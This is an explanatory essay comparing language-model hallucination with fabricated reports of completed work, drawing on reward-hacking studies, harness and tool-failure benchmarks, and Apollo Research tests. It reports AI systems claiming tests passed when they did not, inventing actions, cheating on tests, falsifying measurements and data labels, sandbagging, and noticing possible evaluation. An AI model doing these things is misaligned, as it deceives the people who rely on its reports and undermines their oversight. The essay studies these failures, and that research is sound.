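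*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared training that rewards cheating with ordinary training on coding tasks. It tested two models on problems whose tests conflict with the task, so passing the tests is a sign of cheating. After ordinary training, the models cheated on 0.5% and 6.4% of one set of these problems, compared with 52% and 13% after training that rewarded cheating. The models rewarded for cheating also cheated when the researchers took away the tools they had trained with. Neither study measured whether the models lied about what they had done, so the evidence linking cheating on tests to misdescribing the work still comes mainly from o3-mini.

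One experiment complicates the distinction between the two kinds of fabrication. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained a model to write biographies under a reward with three components, including one for detail and one for correctness. With nothing to discourage reward hacking, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The model had learned to pad its biographies with exact dates, award years and names of institutions, many of them false. These are invented facts about the outside world, much like the details of a made-up court case, but the model learned to produce them through reinforcement learning that rewarded specifics without checking them strictly enough.

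So reward hacking can't be what sets invented actions apart, because it produces invented facts as well. A weaker version of the view is still defensible. Some invented facts come from ignorance and others from training that rewarded specifics, whereas most invented test runs come from training, since ignorance is rarely a plausible explanation for them. This version no longer puts invented facts and invented actions in separate classes, and it groups some fabricated citations with fabricated actions.

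### Why OpenAI treats false reports separately

OpenAI gives two reasons in the Astra card for paying special attention to deception of users. The first is that a model that misrepresents its work interferes with people's ability to supervise it. If the agent tells the law firm's developer that two tests failed, she will look at those tests, but if it tells her that all 48 passed, she will probably release the program. Someone who reads a brief closely can find an invented case, but a false report affects which parts of the work anyone reads. As people hand agents longer tasks and read less of the output, they depend more on reports, and false ones do more damage.

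This is a good reason to treat false reports as more serious, but it would hold even if every one were an honest mistake or a guess, so it isn't evidence about their cause. OpenAI's second reason does concern cause. The company thinks such deception is a plausible proxy for a model's general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of other safety considerations. If so, models that misreport their work more often should also ignore restrictions more often. GPT-6 Astra did both less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI changed so much between the two that the comparison can't show whether one tendency causes both behaviors.

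The card's description of misbehaviour in coding fits the second reason. OpenAI attributes the misbehaviour mostly to overeagerness to complete the task and to assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. It lists deceptive reports alongside getting around restrictions and careless destructive actions. Training that rewards only finished tasks might be enough to produce false reports, even without a grader that rewards lying, because a false report is one more way to get a task counted as finished.

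OpenAI also separates the two kinds of fabrication, putting factual errors under hallucinations and false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or background work under alignment. It hasn't always made this distinction, as its deception figures for GPT-5.2 also counted fabricated facts and citations.

### What "hallucination" covered

The complaint about the word "hallucination" is that it covers two different failures. In one, the model gives no sign of knowing its answer is wrong. In the other, the model shows that it knows the truth, or at least that it knows it lacks an answer, and writes something false anyway. Mowshowitz's review of o3 lists hallucinations and lying as separate problems, and his later post calls o3 a liar. The word "hallucination" leaves out the most important part of one report he collected, in which a user gave o3 a hard puzzle and saw it write in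 its reasoning that it should fabricate an answer to satisfy the user.

By 2026 Mowshowitz was less worried about hallucination and more worried about deception. In *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, his review of the Astra card, he writes that hallucination "used to be a big problem". He still worries that recent models will be wrong, but no longer that they will make things up. Deception concerns him more because he thinks Astra misbehaves less often but hides it better. These are one experienced user's impressions, and he cannot count the lies he fails to notice.

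A commenter on the copy of *o3 Is a Lying Liar* posted to LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that some of o3's false claims were too pointless to be lies. For example, o3 would say that it had spent a weekend reading some documents when it had taken 36 seconds. Nobody would believe this, and a user who did would be less pleased, but a person given the same task might say it truthfully. The commenter called this improvisation, in which o3 plays a human character and makes up the details, as models do before post-training. The commenter conceded that the claims about the laptop and the phone calls were different, since o3 might conceivably gain something if the user believed them.

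The incentive calculation doesn't explain the weekend. A defender could answer that a habit learned where it is rewarded carries over to situations where it isn't, but that could explain almost any false claim a model makes. It seems better to accept that o3 improvised some of its inventions, and to apply the learned-misreporting view only to claims that make the work look more finished or better checked than it was.

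The opposite objection is that invented facts are dishonest too. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a blog post first titled "Lies, Not Hallucinations", also blames training that rewards guessing, and adds that researchers who look inside a model while it hallucinates find active features related to deception. If that holds generally, ChatGPT's invented court cases and o3's invented test runs would both be bluffs, and the word "hallucination" would have obscured one kind of failure rather than two. Those who want to class misreported work separately have to rely on the difference between guessing without knowing the answer and denying something known to be true.

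### What the view predicts

If misreporting is a separate, learned failure, a model that invents an action should usually have the truth available. When it falsely claims to have run tests, for example, the log in its context should show no test run, and its internal activations should differ depending on whether it ran them. When a model invents a court case, this kind of evidence should more often be missing. A finding that agents that invent test runs have mostly lost track of what they did would count heavily against the view.

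On this view, the effect of reasoning training on fabricated actions should depend on how developers grade the training tasks. If graders accept final reports without checking them, false claims about work should rise, even if the model invents fewer facts. If graders check the reports, false claims should fall, as they did in the baseline o3-mini. ChatGPT's 2023 claim to have double-checked a case predates reasoning training, so a supporter of this view has to attribute it to human raters who liked reassuring answers, or accept that it was a guess rather than learned misreporting.

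On this view, a remedy for invented facts should do little for false reports of work, and vice versa. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" about birthdays and case law should barely change how often it makes false claims about test runs. Grading its reports against the log should reduce those claims without making invented cases any rarer. And if the incentive works as calculated, false reports should persist longest in the kinds of work that graders don't check.

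## The view that the fault lies in the surrounding system

Another view of fabrication puts most of the blame on the software people build around a model, such as the harness that executes an agent's tool calls or a grader that reads only the agent's closing summary. On this view, that software produces many fabrications, and others get through because people have no routine for checking. An invented test run is then mainly a sign of immature engineering.

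This view overlaps with the view that models learn to misreport their work, since both hold that poor graders contribute to the problem. But a model that has learned to misreport keeps that tendency after training, in every product built on it. If the harness is at fault, the same model should report accurately once engineers repair the harness, without retraining.

### A forecast that no tool returned

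The clearest example of a faulty harness is the one Gurram used to test thirteen agents on simulated tools. Most of these tools always return the same output for the same request, so Gurram's validator can work out what a correct run looks like for each task. It checks which tools ran and with what values, whether any booking or order went through correctly, and whether the figures in the answer came from the right tool output. It uses no language model or human judge.

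In this harness the model writes its tool requests as plain text and ends the run with a line labelled as its final answer. A fabricated forecast can arise like this:

1. A user asks about the weather in Mumbai.
2. The model writes a request for the weather tool and, in the same stretch of text, goes on to write a final answer that includes a temperature.
3. The parser, the part of the harness that reads the model's text, finds both a request and a final answer. Its rules give priority to the final answer.
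4. The harness ends the run and passes on the answer without executing the request, so the temperature came from no tool.

Harnesses of this kind usually keep a model from inventing a tool's output by using a stop sequence, a piece of text at which the software cuts the model off. Gurram's harness had none. LangChain's *create_react_agent*, a function in a popular toolkit for building agents, has one by default. It stops the model at the label that introduces a tool's output, according to the documentation to avoid hallucination. A model that skipped the label and went straight to its final answer would get past this guard. Gurram suggests that a harness could also reject any final answer that follows an unexecuted request.

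The table gives the rates for eight of the thirteen models.

| Model | Runs | Runs without a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 126 | 42.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 190 | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 81 | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 78 | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 120 | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 30 | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 2 | 0.5% |
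| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the rule that counted fabrications missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged in the same runs. Gemini-2.0-Flash's rate was 65.5% based on the language model's flags.

Gurram rightly limits these results to this one harness. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs here and in 93.5% when it used native function calling, a built-in format for tool requests. The harness also didn't tell the models which parameters each tool expected. When Gurram added that information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ordinary runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. LangChain describes its own version of this design as older and "not well-suited for production applications", so the rates probably overstate what happens in current products. Gurram also kept no step-by-step logs for the freely downloadable models, so nobody can confirm that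 the parser caused Hermes's rate, the highest in the table.

Whether the tools are simulated seems to matter less than the harness. In a separate pilot, four OpenAI models fabricated results on 13.8% of tasks with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Poor scoring can hide fabrication. The benchmark's reference answers only describe the task, for example "Weather analysis for Mumbai". A text comparison with these references gave Gemini-2.0-Flash 63.4%, because its answers mentioned the right city. The validator gave it 5.6% on the same runs. Annotators working from the same references made similar mistakes. Gurram found eight disagreements between the validator and the majority verdict of three annotators over runs in which the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. A developer who chose models by the text comparison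 would have ranked Gemini-2.0-Flash above o3-mini, which scored 54.3% on it but 77.1% with the validator.

### Commands that change on the way

A harness can also execute a command that differs from the one the model wrote, because the command first passes through several programs that each read the text again and may alter it. For example, if one program strips the quotation marks from an instruction to print the word "test", the instruction will instead print a variable called test.

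Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often this happens in practice. They collected 47,828 shell calls (commands an agent sends to the operating system) from 261 working sessions in which six developers at one company used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on Windows. To see what arrived without running the commands again, they replaced the program that would have executed each command with one that reported the text it received. They then used the receiving program's own rules to decide whether the text still meant the same thing.

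Claude Code's Bash tool altered 902 (12.0%) of the 7,491 commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Across all 47,828 calls and both products, the rate was about 2.5%, because most of the other commands were too simple to go wrong. The tool often merged pairs of backslashes into single ones. In 80.7% of those cases, the wrong action ran without any reported error.

Suppose the agent that maintains the law firm's deadline program has to save a network address that begins with two backslashes. It writes the correct command, but the tool merges the two backslashes into one and saves an address that doesn't work. The system reports no error, so the agent tells the developer that it has saved the address. The log contains the correct command and supports the agent's statement. The statement is false but not fabricated, because the agent based it on a source that was wrong.

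Gurram deliberately produced a similar fault by changing one value in an agent's first request after the model had written it, for example from London to Manchester. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered request ran without an error message, agents failed about two-thirds of the tasks they had solved without the change. It was rare for agents to notice that the output was for the wrong city and ask again.

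Error messages can also mislead an agent. Yang and colleagues found 426 Bash or Python commands that failed because the receiving program could not parse them. In 306 of these cases, the agent had written a valid command, but the software damaged it before it reached that program. The agent saw an error message about its own text and often rewrote the valid command.

This weakens studies that judge agents from transcripts alone. A transcript records the command the model wrote and the result, but not the text that the receiving program got. Yang and colleagues used a published method in which a language model identifies the cause of failed commands from their transcripts. It attributed 97 of 102 failures to the agent's model, although the software between the model and the receiving program had caused 56 of them, according to labels that two people had agreed on. Two other published methods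 attributed failures to that software about as often when it was not at fault as when it was.

Yang and colleagues drew the 102 failures separately from each group that their own method had identified, not at random from everything that went wrong. So "more than half" describes the sample and doesn't estimate the share of all agent failures caused by software. The problem also depends heavily on the platform. On Linux, where the harness passed a command to the shell as a single argument, all of the more than 160,000 commands the researchers checked arrived intact. Some Linux harnesses instead type commands into an interactive terminal, and these altered some commands.

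Faults in the surrounding system could explain the findings of some transcript studies of fabrication better than others. If an agent claims to have run the tests but the log shows no request to run them, the system had nothing to alter, so the claim is false. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's example of an employee's revenue report, which Claude said it had verified without running the program. Studies that count false claims of success are less conclusive, because the agent may have received a misleading sign of success. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed, but the paper doesn't separate agents that ignored an error from agents that never saw one.

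Repairing the surrounding system can remove some false reports. Yang and colleagues found 26 runs with two Qwen models in which a Linux terminal had misread an exclamation mark, and five of these ended with the agent claiming a success it hadn't achieved. After they fixed how the terminal handled the character, none did. The numbers are small and the team was testing its own repair tool, but the model was the same before and after.

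The repairs are also often simple. *QuoteBench* (2026), a set of 56 tasks about quotation marks and special characters, found that either correct escaping or using a temporary file removed all the damage.

### Tools that report success and return nothing

Sometimes a tool receives the command intact but returns nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. An agent running on Gemini-2.5-Flash had to look up an exact value, such as a bank balance, with a tool that always failed. Some failures returned an error status. Others returned the status "ok" even though the value was missing, garbled, out of date or blacked out.

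When the tool returned an error status, the agent reported the failure honestly every time under the researchers' standard instructions. When the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of its answers were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as dishonest if it states a value the tool didn't supply, refuses and gives a false reason, or repeats garbled text as if it were the balance. Not every dishonest answer therefore contains an invented number.

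This is strong evidence for blaming the software, because only the tool's output changed while the model stayed the same. Sethi and colleagues also examined the instructions that nine agent frameworks ship with, and none of them covers what a model should do when a tool fails. When they added a short instruction to their own prompt that made the agent write a line marking the lookup as OK or FAILED before answering, dishonest answers fell from 97 of 688 to 6. Other wordings told the agent to verify the result but gave it no explicit way to report a failure, and these helped less.

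This result could also support the guessing account, since the extra line gives the model a recognised way to abstain. The experiment is also limited because most of the results come from one model, the tools were dummies, and a model from the same family judged the answers. Nor does it match complaints that Opus 4.8 invented output in Claude Code even after a cancellation notice. If those complaints are accurate, an explicit failure message doesn't always stop an agent from inventing output.

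### Who has to check

Courts take a version of this view. They accept that a chatbot may invent cases, and under Rule 11 they hold the lawyer who signs the brief responsible for checking it. The lawyer knows what the brief is for, can look up its cases before filing, and, unlike the chatbot, can be fined. A judge can apply this rule without knowing why the chatbot invented anything. If the law excused lawyers whenever the software was to blame, sanctions hearings would have to examine how the software worked.

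The argument also applies to agents in several respects. A developer is responsible for a program she releases, whether a false "all tests passed" came from a guess, a bad grader or a broken harness. She can check that claim without relying on the model by opening the log or running the tests herself. Asking the model whether it ran them is no better than asking ChatGPT whether a court case is real.

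The duty is harder to carry out with an agent, though. A brief cites perhaps ten or sixty cases, while an agent may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon. An opposing lawyer has every reason to look for invented cases, but usually nobody has the same reason to check an agent's report. Law reports also exist independently of the lawyer and the chatbot, whereas the harness that writes an agent's log may be the part that failed. A careful reader would have accepted the log in the network-address example.

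Bug reports show that users rarely get a visible warning when a model makes a false statement. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, examined reports from four open-source agent projects, including Codex, and found 255 bugs that appeared only when a particular harness received a particular model response. In 20 of them the model had made a statement that didn't fit the facts on the user's machine, and 18 of those caused no crash or error message. Codex told one user that it had started the program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls.

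Users and developers often disagreed about who should fix such bugs. Of the 20 fabrication reports, one led to a repair in the harness, developers blamed the model in five, and the rest ended without a clear decision. In one case an agent promised to keep working after its run had ended. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, and a developer replied that there was little to do except train the model better. The user's suggestion seems right, because a notice would have kept anyone from waiting on the false promise, even though it wouldn't have prevented it. Chen and colleagues advise users to audit agents on critical tasks, which is close to the courts' position.

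Many of the people who file invented cases have no lawyer, and many people who use agents can't read a log, so a duty to check is hard for them to meet. A company that sells them an agent is better placed to build the check into the product, with signed receipts for tool calls or automatic searches of a case registry. The rule that the signer must check settles who answers for an error, but it doesn't excuse the people who built the tool. It also doesn't explain why the model produced the error, and whether invented cases and invented test runs are the same failure depends on that explanation.

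### What a harness fault can't explain

The parser explains why a weather request never ran, but not why the model wrote a temperature before any tool had answered. In this harness the software let the fabrication through, but the model supplied it. All thirteen agents ran under the same parser, yet GPT-4o never fabricated a result, while Gemini-2.0-Flash did so in at least 38.5% of runs. Gurram calls fabrication in this setting a joint product of model and harness. The figures support that, since models differed within the same harness and Qwen2.5-14B behaved differently in another one.

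This view explains o3's fabrications much less well. Transluce tested a version without tools, so no request could go missing and no program could return a misleading result. According to a summary of Transluce's findings posted on SegmentFault, a Chinese site for programmers, o3 described its laptop as a 2021 MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip and 32 GB of memory, and gave the versions of its operating system and of Python. The missing tools might explain why o3 mentioned running code, but they don't explain where it got the memory size.

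They also don't explain what o3 did when the user objected. No tool or shell command ran between the user's complaint about the prime number and o3's story about the clipboard. The removal of o3's earlier reasoning could have left a gap, but o3 still came up with the clipboard story itself.

Claude's false "verified end-to-end" is also a problem for this view, because the harness apparently worked. Better software could have caught the claim by comparing it with the log, but that would show only that the surrounding system let the false report through, not that the system produced it.

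The view that the surrounding system is at fault best explains fabricated results, where a missing or misleading tool output can lead the model to invent one. It explains fabricated actions less well, and it is weakest when a model keeps defending its claim to have taken an action that nothing in its surroundings suggested.

### Predictions

If the surrounding system is mostly to blame, most fabrications should occur when the software has failed to give the model the truth, either because a tool returned nothing or because it returned something false marked as a success. Fabrication should be rare where the harness reports the failure plainly, as it does in Sethi and colleagues' error cases. Frequent fabrication right after a clear error message would be evidence against this view, as would a model claiming to have run a test it never requested.

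This view predicts that reasoning training will have little effect on the fabrication rate when the harness and tools stay the same. If the rate changes sharply, the cause lies in the model. The view also predicts that moving one model between harnesses will change its rate more than swapping models within one harness. Gurram's results don't settle this, because they include only one such move, and its effect was measured in tool calls rather than fabrications.

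On this view, changes to the software should reduce fabrication without retraining, and the improvement should last as long as the software stays in place. A stop sequence or an accurate error status should reduce fabricated tool results but not invented court cases. To reduce those, the chatbot would also need a legal database and a rule for what to write when a search finds nothing. A model that behaves well in a carefully built harness should start fabricating again if it is moved to a carelessly built one.

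## Does the model have the truth available when it fabricates?

A chatbot that invents a court case often seems to lack the truth, while an agent that invents a test run usually seems to have it. ChatGPT had no law library to search in 2023, so it could only have known from its weights whether a court ever decided *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When an agent says it ran a test suite, the text it is continuing normally records whether it did.

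The three views predict different answers. A model that is guessing should lack the truth, one that has learned to misreport should have it, and one with a faulty harness or tool should not have received it.

The difference between court cases and test runs is less sharp than this contrast suggests. To answer honestly about a court case, the model only has to recognize that it doesn't know whether the case exists, and its internal states may contain signs of that. An agent's context can also be less complete or reliable than it looks. ChatGPT removes earlier reasoning before the user's next message, so o3 could not look back at how it had chosen its number. A tool can also return bad data marked as a success.

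### Asking a model about its own references

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can tell its invented references from real ones without looking anything up. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, to list five existing titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They searched the web for each exact title and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

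The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. They asked directly whether the paper existed, ten times, and used the share of yes answers as a score. They also asked indirectly, by having the model name the paper's authors in three separate sessions and then compare the lists. The indirect approach comes from police interviews, where detectives learn more by having witnesses separately describe what a suspect was holding than by asking each whether it was a gun. One model confirmed that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, then credited it to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and to Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

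The models often gave inconsistent authors for invented titles and correct authors for real ones. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a model can in this sense be said to "know" when it is inventing a reference. They also inferred that the problem may lie less in what the model stores during training than in how it generates text. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), which summarises their results, the check reduced the share of inventions among the references it accepted by 20% to 30%, so many would still have got through.

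It is also a little too strong to say that the model "knows." The sign of invention appears only when somebody compares several answers, and ChatGPT had no other attempts to compare when it wrote the Varghese citation. When Schwartz asked whether the case was real, it said yes. If he had opened three new conversations and asked in each who the plaintiff was and what the court decided, he would probably have got three different stories, since even the single opinion ChatGPT wrote for him was inconsistent about who the plaintiff was.

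### Recognising a name

Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether a single run contains a sign that it doesn't know something. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into many separate features that people can try to interpret. They found directions in the activations that show whether the model recognises a person or thing, for instance that it doesn't know a certain athlete or film. These directions also influence the model's behaviour. The researchers call this a form of self-knowledge, because the model represents something about its own abilities.

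Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. According to one blogger's review of the paper, the model declines to answer by default because one circuit treats every name as unfamiliar. When a question mentions someone like Michael Jordan, features for known people and things switch that circuit off. The mechanism misfires when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact the user wants. For example, the name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, may be enough to suppress the refusal, so the model answers a question about him that it can't answer correctly.

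So the internal signal concerns the name rather than the fact the user asked about. ChatGPT seems to have recognised a case's name and guessed the rest in *Mata*, where it cited *Zicherman*, a real Supreme Court decision, with the wrong court and year.

*Varghese* fits less well, because Schwartz asked for cases on a point of law and ChatGPT invented the name itself. Any sign that the name was unfamiliar could have appeared only after ChatGPT had written it, and a chat model can't delete what it has written. This is one reason to expect the recognition circuit to protect users better when they ask about a particular case than when they ask for a list.

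A model's behaviour can reveal some of the same information. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test, GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When the instructions removed the penalty for wrong guesses, it answered more questions, but only about 9% of the extra answers were right, assuming its original answers didn't change much. So it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, which means it had usable information about what it didn't know.

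SimpleQA asks for short facts, not legal authorities, and GPT-5-mini is much newer than the ChatGPT that Schwartz used. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that models that invent citations have no sign that they may be wrong. Although they usually can't tell that a case doesn't exist, some can tell with moderate accuracy that they are unlikely to be right. This is consistent with the guessing view, whose scoring argument already assumes that the model is unsure.

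### Breaking an agent's tools on purpose

When an agent takes actions, researchers can control what true information it receives. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks in a sandbox with real files, databases, a command shell and a small local web server. Each task took two to seven tool calls. In each run the researchers broke one particular call, using one of nine faults, including a timeout, a refused permission, a locked database, garbled output and a result with some of the data missing. Retrying cleared three of the faults half the time and never cleared the other six. Every task had another route to the right answer.

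Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the correct one and classified it as correct, an honest failure that gave no result, or fabricated, meaning that it asserted a wrong or unsupported value. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, fabricated answers made up 25.9% of the total for Llama-3.1-8B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B and 5.5% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-V4. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often, so being good at a task doesn't guarantee that a model will fail honestly.

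Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when the tool returned partial data, and in no more than 16.4% with any other fault. The kind of fault explained 6.1% of the variation between runs and the choice of model explained 3.8%, so most of the variation came from something else.

Kaynar and colleagues found that, when a fault never cleared, agents fabricated more often after few retries than after many. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and admitted failure in 82.2%, while agents that repeated it once or not at all fabricated in 20.7%. The researchers call the mechanism silent ingestion, in which the agent takes faulty data as valid the first time it arrives and builds an answer on it. When data came back partial or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer.

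To confirm that the returned content was responsible, the researchers broke the same call in the same place and changed only what came back. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a plain refusal. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four models, barely changed, from 37% to 33%, so some agents invent an answer even when an error message says there is no data.

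The agents also did worse when they acted without writing a chain of thought. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% while the share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, so the extra fabrications replaced honest admissions of failure. With partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%. The tools failed in the same ways in both conditions, so in many runs the context must have contained evidence of the failure, and the agents noticed it more often when they first wrote down how they interpreted the result. The truth was available in those runs in the sense that the evidence was in the context, but the agent needed a further step to draw the conclusion.

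Sometimes an agent needed only one more command to find the truth. The researchers normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted that restriction for the runs where agents were denied access to a file, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from zero to 4.2%.

### A wrong total with nothing invented

In one run an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the right figure was $48,750. The tool had returned only half the rows, and the agent had added them up correctly. The agent didn't detect the error, but every number in its sum came from the database, so it fabricated nothing if fabrication means specific content that the model had no source for. A similar case is the coding agent that saves a damaged network address because the harness altered its command.

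Kaynar and colleagues count the $32,000 as a fabrication, which is reasonable for their purpose because it misleads a reader of the report as much as an invented figure would. But this choice has a large effect on their rates. They ran the partial-data fault 324 times without any safeguard, and 38.3% of those runs produced fabricated answers. That is about 124 of the roughly 363 fabricated answers across all faults. So about a third of the fabrications they counted came from the fault that most easily produces honest arithmetic on incomplete data. Some of those answers will still have been inventions, and in 84 runs the fault fired but changed nothing, so any mistake there had another cause.

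Their attempt to catch fabrications supports this reading. They added a stronger model as a monitor, which watches the run after an error appears and sends the agent corrections. Before accepting a final answer, the monitor uses ordinary code to check whether the main figures appear in the tool results and whether totals match the rows. A language model then checks that the answer addresses the question. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

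With partial data, however, the fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with the code checks alone it didn't fall at all. A total computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, because it acts only after an error and none appeared. Instructing the agent to report missing data and never make up a value didn't help with partial data either (38% to 40%), although it reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when access to the file was denied.

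"Fabrication" in the paper's title therefore covers two situations, and the truth was available in only one of them. The agent with half the rows did not have it, at least not without looking further. An agent that states a figure after a "permission denied" message did have the relevant truth, which was that it had no figure. But the tasks offered other routes to the answer, so a wrong figure could also come from a workaround that went wrong. Only the log can show whether a tool ever returned the number.

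### Failures marked as successes

Sethi and colleagues closed off those other routes. Their benchmark has 1,024 questions, spread evenly over 16 invented company systems, such as banking, orders and medical results, and eight kinds of tool failure. The tool returns the same useless reply however often the agent calls it. For their main analysis they dropped 336 questions that asked for something the tool doesn't provide, because an agent that refuses those by saying its tool can't help is telling the truth.

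With an ordinary business prompt, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 14.1% of the remaining 688 dishonestly, nearly always by presenting a value. The rate was still 10.2% without any instruction about tool output in the prompt, so the instructions didn't create the behaviour. The main factor was whether the tool's reply explicitly indicated the failure. The table compares these rates with those from the sandbox for the most similar faults, and includes some faults that only one team tried.

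| What the tool returned | Kaynar and colleagues: fabricated answers | Sethi and colleagues: dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data cut short | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Garbled data | 16.4% | 23.3% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | – |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 0% |
| Network or server error | 13.9% | 0% |
| Value blacked out, status "ok" | – | 45.3% |
| Outdated data, status "ok" | – | 18.6% |

Cut-off data was the worst fault in the sandbox experiment but the mildest of the unannounced faults in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, because different things were cut off. Sethi and colleagues ended the reply before the value the user had asked for, so the agent could see that it was missing and report it. In the sandbox, the agent received a shorter list of normal rows, with nothing to show that any were missing.

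The rows for timeouts and server errors are harder to reconcile. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference, since in the controlled comparison DeepSeek-V4 also never fabricated after a plain refusal, while the small Llama model did so a third of the time. The design of the sandbox tasks may explain another part, because they had several steps and included other data, which gave agents more ways to end up with a wrong figure.

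The most revealing fault was redaction, where the tool's reply contained "[REDACTED]" in place of the balance. The agent could see that the reply didn't give the balance, yet this fault produced more dishonest answers than any other.

The OK-or-FAILED line that Sethi and colleagues added to the prompt also provides evidence about what information the model had. When the agent wrote FAILED, between 99.7% and 99.9% of the answers that followed were honest. The replies were as useless as before, but the same model now classified them correctly, so the evidence for an honest answer had already been in the context.

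The instruction gave the model somewhere to record the result and also listed failures to look for, including a redacted placeholder and unreadable text. Instructions that told the model to verify the data but named no failure state still cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 6.5% and 4.5%, which suggests that the model often didn't need the list.

These results support learned misreporting less than they support the other two views. An agent that had learned to hide failures should have hidden timeouts too, but this agent reported every one.

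### Labels falsified with the data at hand

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a case of data falsification that neither missing information nor faulty tools explains well. The test simulated research on model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. A near-final version of GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. OpenAI describes the results in Astra's system card.

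In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of the systems under study, and Astra produced no false labels. The earlier rate would have produced about 34, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. A sentence or two about consequences can't have taught the model how to label data, so Astra must have been able to produce correct labels in the first set of runs, whether it wrote false ones knowingly or filled them in without looking at the data properly. In some follow-up conversations, it also repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

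Apollo Research had seen similar behaviour in earlier models. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 submitting falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations, although it was deceptive less often than o3. According to Apollo's summary of its scheming research, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks or denied what it had done earlier.

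A model that alters measurements to pass an audit had the originals, so this behavior is the clearest evidence for the view that models misreport things they could report correctly. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because Apollo builds its scenarios to bring out deception and the goals in GPT-5's instructions strongly influenced what it did. The 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from only 100 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 46%, though Astra's rate is far below that range.

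In 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore regards Astra's low rates as little evidence about the model either way. The false labels are also harder to interpret, because a model that thinks the setting is an exercise may treat a false label as part of the exercise.

The model that produced false labels misdescribed data, whereas an agent that falsely says "I ran the suite" misdescribes its own conduct. Both claims contradict evidence in the context, unlike an invented court case.

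### Getting a model to report what it knows

If a model has the truth available but writes something else, it might be possible to elicit the truth. Anthropic tested many ways of doing so. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, count a statement as a lie if the model that produced it believes it is false, whether or not the model meant to deceive. They therefore have to show what a model believes.

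To check whether the model has the truth available, the researchers usually remove whatever pushes it towards the falsehood and ask again. In one of their five settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions correctly after a neutral introduction and incorrectly when the user appears to want the answer in order to harm someone. Since the model can produce the right answer, ignorance doesn't explain the wrong one. In another setting, the researchers trained Claude to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password. The remaining three involve a model that follows a coded instruction and denies it, a model trained to conceal a goal, and the MASK benchmark, in which instructions pressure the model to state something false.

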